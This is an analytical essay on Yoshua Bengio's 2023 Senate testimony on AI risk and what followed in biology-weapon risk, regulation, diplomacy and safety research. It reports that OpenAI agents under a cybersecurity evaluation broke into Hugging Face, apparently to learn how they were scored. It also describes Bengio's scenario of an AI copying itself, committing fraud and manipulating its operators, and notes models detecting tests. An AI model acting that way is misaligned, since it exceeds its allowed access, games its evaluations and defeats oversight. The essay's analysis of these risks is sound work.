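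Bengio told the senators that good regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI appearing "by maybe a factor of 100", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He attributed the figure to "my calculations" but did not explain them, and they do not appear in his written testimony or the FAQ. The access arithmetic gives a hundredfold reduction if each user has a one in a hundred thousand chance of causing a disaster, but nothing indicates that he reached the figure that way, so it is safest to treat it as an expert's guess. He added that regulation would not bring the risk to zero, especially from people who ignore the rules, so he also wanted work on defences.

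### Objections and replies

Critics often argue that defenders will have powerful AI too, and probably more of it, since most people do not want a catastrophe. Bengio agreed that AI could help detect pathogens, stop fraud and protect computers, but said defenders would first need AI that was itself safe, and nobody yet knew how to guarantee that. He was most worried about a sudden jump, in which one group finds a better algorithm, runs it on the enormous existing computing resources, and gets a system far ahead of everyone else's. Many weaker defensive systems might not help much then. The objection is much stronger if progress is gradual, and Bengio accepted that slow enough progress would give society a chance to adapt.

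Russell told the hearing that defence might require changing computers themselves. Computers now run almost any code that isn't identified as a virus. He wanted machines that would run code only with proof that it was safe, so that bad actors would have to build their own hardware at a cost of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

Bengio argued that an AI could cause harm in the physical world even without a body. He asked the senators to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account. It might copy itself to other computers, make money through fraud or financial trading, and pay people to do whatever it could not. He linked to a Vice article about GPT-4 hiring an unwitting worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. In the FAQ he noted that computers already run energy grids, supply chains and much of the military. He thought keeping a system off the internet would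 help, but its operators would still have to talk to it, and it might manipulate them.

These replies refute the claim that software cannot cause physical harm, but they are less useful for judging how likely the harm is. Bengio argued mostly by asking whether each step would be impossible, and concluded that nobody could strongly guarantee that it would be. Many things that nobody can rule out are still improbable, and most of these steps also assume a superhuman system.

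Many people found the danger too speculative. The FAQ gives the strongest form of their argument, which is that distant and poorly understood risks should count for much less, and that extinction is so uncertain that we should basically ignore it. Bengio agreed that uncertainty should count, but said that the size of the possible loss should too. He also distinguished an unlikely event from one whose details are uncertain, and thought we should respond to the second kind by studying the details. This is a good argument for research, but it supports burdensome restrictions only if the probability is more than tiny. For that, he relied on experts who judged it "far from negligible".

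Others worried that talk of extinction would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Bengio compared setting aside future risks for this reason to ignoring future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He argued that audits and oversight would help with both present and future harm.

### Biology since the hearing

Amodei warned that AI could be misused to make biological weapons. He told the senators that some steps required knowledge that was not on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI of 2023 could supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, or by some time between July 2025 and July 2026.

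*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the very start of that period. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without instructions or human help. Of these participants, 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

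Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The AI group succeeded more often at four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is also consistent with AI making no difference. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

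This is good evidence that a chatbot could not turn a novice into a competent virologist in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also got further through the procedures and did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models often failed by giving incorrect DNA sequences, which newer models may do less often. The trial tested only novices, so it doesn't show what AI can do for a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill.

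Anthropic's judgements suggest that the danger has grown. In 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with such weapons to require stricter safeguards, so it released the model with them, according to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. By September 2026 it was using two thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the lower one, CB-1, as meaningfully helping someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can in effect replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty. Three weeks later it treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way, in that model's *System Card* (2026).

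In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted results from an exercise in which specialist teams used the model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that these methods would catch a sudden leap in advance.

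Anthropic sets these thresholds and decides whether its own products have crossed them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so decisions made before and after the update may not be comparable. Outsiders can check only what the company publishes. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found no automated test for CB-2 newer than one Anthropic introduced in May.

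Anthropic worries about misuse by experts as well as novices. The company said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*.

Amodei's forecast therefore looks too early for complete beginners but roughly right about the direction and pace. Just over three years after the hearing, his company judged that its best model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, which is still less than supplying every missing piece.

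### Loss of control and the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in an August report that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The break-in resembles Bengio's contract because the agents pursued their task by means that the people who set it had not intended. It also supports one step in his third scenario, since the agents seized unauthorized access because it was useful. But finding out how a test is scored is different from trying to stay switched on, so the break-in is not evidence of whether the agents would have resisted a shutdown.

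Anthropic became somewhat more worried about misalignment that summer. In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", saying it was less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

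## What Bengio asked governments to do, and what they did

Bengio asked the senators for regulation backed by international agreement, far more safety research, and countermeasures in case the rules failed. He wanted urgent work on all three, preferably starting within months.

### One agency, with licences and audits

At the end of the hearing, Bengio gave two reasons for wanting a single federal agency. Ten agencies could regulate AI in their own fields, but the country would need a single body to negotiate with other countries. Congress also could not write every protection into law, since nobody knew what the rules should be in one, two or three years. He cited Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as an example of an agile law, because it set broad objectives and left the details to regulations that officials could change more quickly.

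In his written testimony, Bengio proposed licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems. Developers would have to register any advanced system trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and independent auditors would check it for potential harm. Only licensed organisations could obtain the code or trained model of a system above some threshold of ability. He wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. He also wanted AI to receive closer scrutiny than drugs, transport or nuclear power.

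Some of his other ideas were more drastic. He suggested tying every social media and email account to someone who had registered in person with an ID. He also wanted strict requirements or bans on highly advanced systems trained with methods, such as reinforcement learning, that can give them unforeseen goals, until there was clear evidence that the systems were safe. OpenAI instead went on to use reinforcement learning to train o1, and other leading developers soon adopted similar methods.

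Licensing could leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Bengio warned in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the Journal of Democracy, that whoever controlled the few permitted laboratories might hold dangerously excessive power. To address this risk, he said in his testimony that a "substantial fraction" of the licensed organisations should be required to spread the benefits, through public funding or a duty to serve the global public good.

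This would broaden the range of licence holders, but Bengio did not say how large the fraction should be or how public bodies would afford enough computing power to keep up. A public laboratory two years behind the leading company would do little to balance that company's power. He also did not say who would choose the licensees, which matters if the government itself wants to hold on to power.

Blumenthal also worried that agencies often come to serve the industries they regulate. He proposed letting citizens sue AI companies directly, and the witnesses nodded.

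### Proof before training

By December 2023, Bengio wanted stricter rules. In July he had proposed banning powerful systems that were not convincingly safe, but had not specified who had to show that they were safe. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI risk, he proposed that developers of potentially catastrophic systems must demonstrate that the systems would be safe before fully training them. Drug companies similarly must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Under his proposal, the government could halt development, and the regulator would have a one-way off-switch.

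He argued that putting the burden of proof on companies would change how they spent their money. A company gains little by looking for dangers when that is the government's job, but it has to pay for safety research if it can't proceed without evidence of safety.

But Bengio had told the senators in July that no advanced AI system was demonstrably safe against loss of control. Taken literally, his new rule would have stopped the training of the most powerful systems until researchers learned how to show that they were. He seems to have accepted this, since he wrote that uncontrollable AI must never be built. He also conceded that people often don't know a system's properties before they build it, so regulators would have to use a rough proxy, such as computing power, to decide which projects to cover. They would need to keep adjusting the threshold as developers learned to get more capability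 from less computing power.

### What happened in Washington

Blumenthal and Hawley moved quickly at first, announcing a framework for legislation on September 8, 2023, six weeks after the hearing. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, listed the framework's five parts: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

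Four days later, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the subcommittee that he supported licences for advanced models and an independent agency. At the same hearing, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as "science fiction, not reality", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He also said that no nation or company controlled a choke point in AI development, which contradicts the idea behind Bengio's four factors. Microsoft's support for licences does not ease concerns about concentration of power, because a company of its size can afford a licence more easily than its smaller rivals.

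President Biden acted before Congress did, signing Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. This was close to the registration Bengio had asked for. In his December statement, he called the order an important first step but pointed out that it imposed no controls. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

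The framework's licensing scheme did not become law. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and would require the Department of Energy to test every system above it. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a system without taking part in the testing would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

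The bill is weaker than the fine suggests. It requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them, so a company could release a system that had done badly. The ban doesn't cover internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access. The bill also postpones much of what Bengio wanted. It doesn't require licensing, but has the energy secretary consider it in a plan due within 360 days. That plan would also cover new agencies and the monitoring of AI hardware.

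Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) described the bill as a sign of continuing support in both parties, even as the White House warned that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. By June 2026, the bill had not advanced since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

Meanwhile the White House returned to voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted AI executives and published an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised independent audits and stronger internal controls, but the country's approach remained self-regulatory, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump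 then formed a "Super Intelligence Force", using "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

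Audits were one of Bengio's central requests, so this is progress on the promises of July 2023. But he asked for mandatory standards "beyond voluntary guidelines", and a company that hires its own auditor has some influence over what the auditor examines.

In early December 2026, no US agency had legal authority to license AI developers or their models. Three new bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing Bengio asked for, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that officials already have some informal say over releases. Representative Lori Trahan's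 FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, drafted by two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they are used, even internally. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a system, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Bengio warned the senators about this kind of delay, saying that institutions would need more than five years.

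Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, and have proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Laboratories would need the department's permission for advanced work and would have to give it access to their data centres, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026). Bengio had proposed using criminal law in 2023, when few politicians were discussing the idea.

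California has gone further than Congress. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require a licence. Incident reporting was the measure all three witnesses had endorsed with a nod. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

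### Canada, Europe and China

The Canadian bill that Bengio cited as a model, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), never became law. It was part of a larger privacy bill that lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request. Legislators still had to agree on AIDA's objectives, so its flexible design did not speed its passage.

The European Union came much closer to what he wanted. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure, poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU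 can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The notification requirement works much like registration, but developers still don't need a licence before they start training.

Bengio also wanted an international treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. National regulators would enforce minimum safety standards, and trade barriers would pressure countries that did not join. In December 2023 he suggested excluding those countries from the AI supply chain.

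Bengio compared AI to uranium, which governments keep track of. The comparison works fairly well for chips and data centres, which are large, expensive and hard to hide, but it works badly for trained models. Anyone who has a model's file can copy it, and once copies are on many machines, inspectors can't find them all. Bengio recognised this, and it was one of his reasons for opposing the release of very advanced models.

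Bengio told the senators that China should be the "first interlocutor" on safety rules. A week later, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), addressed to the National AI Advisory Committee, he called talks with China the immediate priority. He proposed that the United States and China agree on how to monitor risks and revise their standards as research progressed. They would also promise not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilise each other's governments and economies. He thought the G7 and other countries would then find it easier to join. He also thought poorer countries should get a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting international monitoring.

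The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI within a year of the testimony. President Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to set up government talks on AI, and officials from both countries met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. After a summit in September 2026, the Trump administration announced a new AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with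 AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

Bengio was right that the two countries could talk about safety while competing, but they have not published any standards that either could hold the other to. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Neither led to anything like the IAEA's inspections. Bengio was still hopeful in early 2026, when he told the newsletter Transformer that an agreement was in countries' rational interest because each wants the others to follow rules.

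### Safety research and the $120 billion comparison

In his oral statement, Bengio asked for spending on AI safety to at least match the world's spending on making AI more capable. Based on Russell's figure of $10 billion a month for AGI start-ups, that would have been about $120 billion a year. The full amount would have been higher, because established companies such as Google and Meta were also spending heavily.

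Actual funding was much smaller. Bengio praised Britain's AI taskforce as a good example of how to begin. The British government had started it with £100 million (roughly $125 million), about a thousandth of Russell's figure for one year's spending. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models. Companies also pay for safety research, but they rarely disclose how much, so nobody can calculate the total with confidence.

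It is also hard to say what would count towards such a target. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and Bengio wrote that solving alignment would have "tremendous commercial value", so a company could relabel much of its ordinary product work as safety research. And governments could not have spent $120 billion well in 2023, when relatively few people worked in the field, so the demand makes more sense as a statement of priorities than as a budget.

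Bengio told Hawley that the money should come through incentives for companies as well as direct investment in non-profit organisations, so he did not expect governments to provide all of it. His later proposal on the burden of proof would have created a very strong incentive for companies. He wanted safety research to be open so that regulators everywhere could use it.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, has done the most to carry out that part of his request. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. The 2026 edition is 220 pages long and draws on 100 experts, according to Transformer. It says that AI's growing scientific abilities have increased the threat of new biological weapons, and that attackers increasingly use AI in real cyberattacks. Testing has also become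 harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested.

The report gives governments a shared account of the evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations. It reviews existing research and does not fund more. At its launch, Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than ways of managing its risks. He said "I really don't know" when Transformer asked whether researchers could solve alignment before AI transformed society.

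### The laboratory network

Bengio expected some people to evade even good regulation, so he wanted laboratories in several democracies to build safe AI systems that would defend people against rogue ones. He called this a "plan B" in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*. He suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

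Bengio proposed independent non-profit laboratories, funded mostly by governments. He thought investors would push for products and market share, while a government in sole control might use the technology against other countries or its own political opponents. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories' work, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computers.

The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret, because a terrorist or rogue AI that could read them might find a way around them. They would also keep within the network any discovery that made AI more capable. But they would share some safety methods with every country, and useful by-products, such as medical advances, with universities and companies.

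Bengio gave several reasons for having more than one laboratory. Different teams would try different approaches, and countries would need to cooperate anyway to deploy the defences. Most importantly, if a democracy became a dictatorship or one laboratory lost control of its system, the other laboratories could respond with systems at least as capable, provided they had all been sharing their progress.

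This proposal is risky because the laboratories would have to build very powerful AI themselves. Bengio wanted their systems to be more intelligent than any rogue AI, which might use the best published research. By December 2023 he described them as frontier laboratories that might each have an AGI. A government outside the group would see a coalition of its rivals secretly building the strongest AI in the world, and might reasonably speed up its own work. Having several laboratories would also give thieves and spies more than one target.

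Bengio saw this danger and told the senators that the work had to be done carefully, "so that we don't create the problem that we're trying to solve". He proposed removing the usual reasons for racing. The laboratories would have no investors, their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance, and several countries would oversee them. They would also work with a global body that included countries outside the coalition.

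These rules might reassure members, but they would do much less to reassure China, which couldn't inspect classified work to check whether the laboratories were obeying them. Bengio's balance among laboratories also assumes that several good systems can stop a bad one of similar ability. That may be true of computer viruses, which defenders can patch against quickly, but an engineered disease could spread before anyone made a vaccine.

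Governments have not built the network Bengio proposed. In November 2024, several of them, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, launched a network of public AI safety institutes, but these institutes share methods for testing AI rather than build a joint defensive system. Bengio still supports the broader idea. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he argued that the world should manage transformative AI as a global public good.

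In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, with about $30 million from philanthropic donors. By Russell's 2023 figure, AGI start-ups were raising that much in a little over two hours. LawZero is developing what he calls Scientist AI, which is non-agentic, meaning that it is designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would consider possible explanations for what it observes and estimate how likely each is to be true. Developers could use it to estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

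Like the network, LawZero is a non-profit meant to protect people from dangerous AI. But it is a single organisation without a coalition of governments behind it, so it gives no protection against the failure of one laboratory or one democracy. It also approaches safety differently, by trying to build a system with no goals that could conflict with ours, whereas the network was meant to keep powerful defensive systems in check through oversight and mutual balance.

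This partly answers the worry about a race, since a system that doesn't act is less useful for seizing power and, as Bengio observed in 2023, has fewer commercial uses. But a good predictor would be valuable to anyone building an agent, and Bengio had already conceded that people could turn a question-answering system into an agent. A Scientist AI can block an agent's dangerous actions only if the agent's operator has installed it. People who ignore safety rules, whom Bengio wanted countermeasures against, would have little reason to install it.
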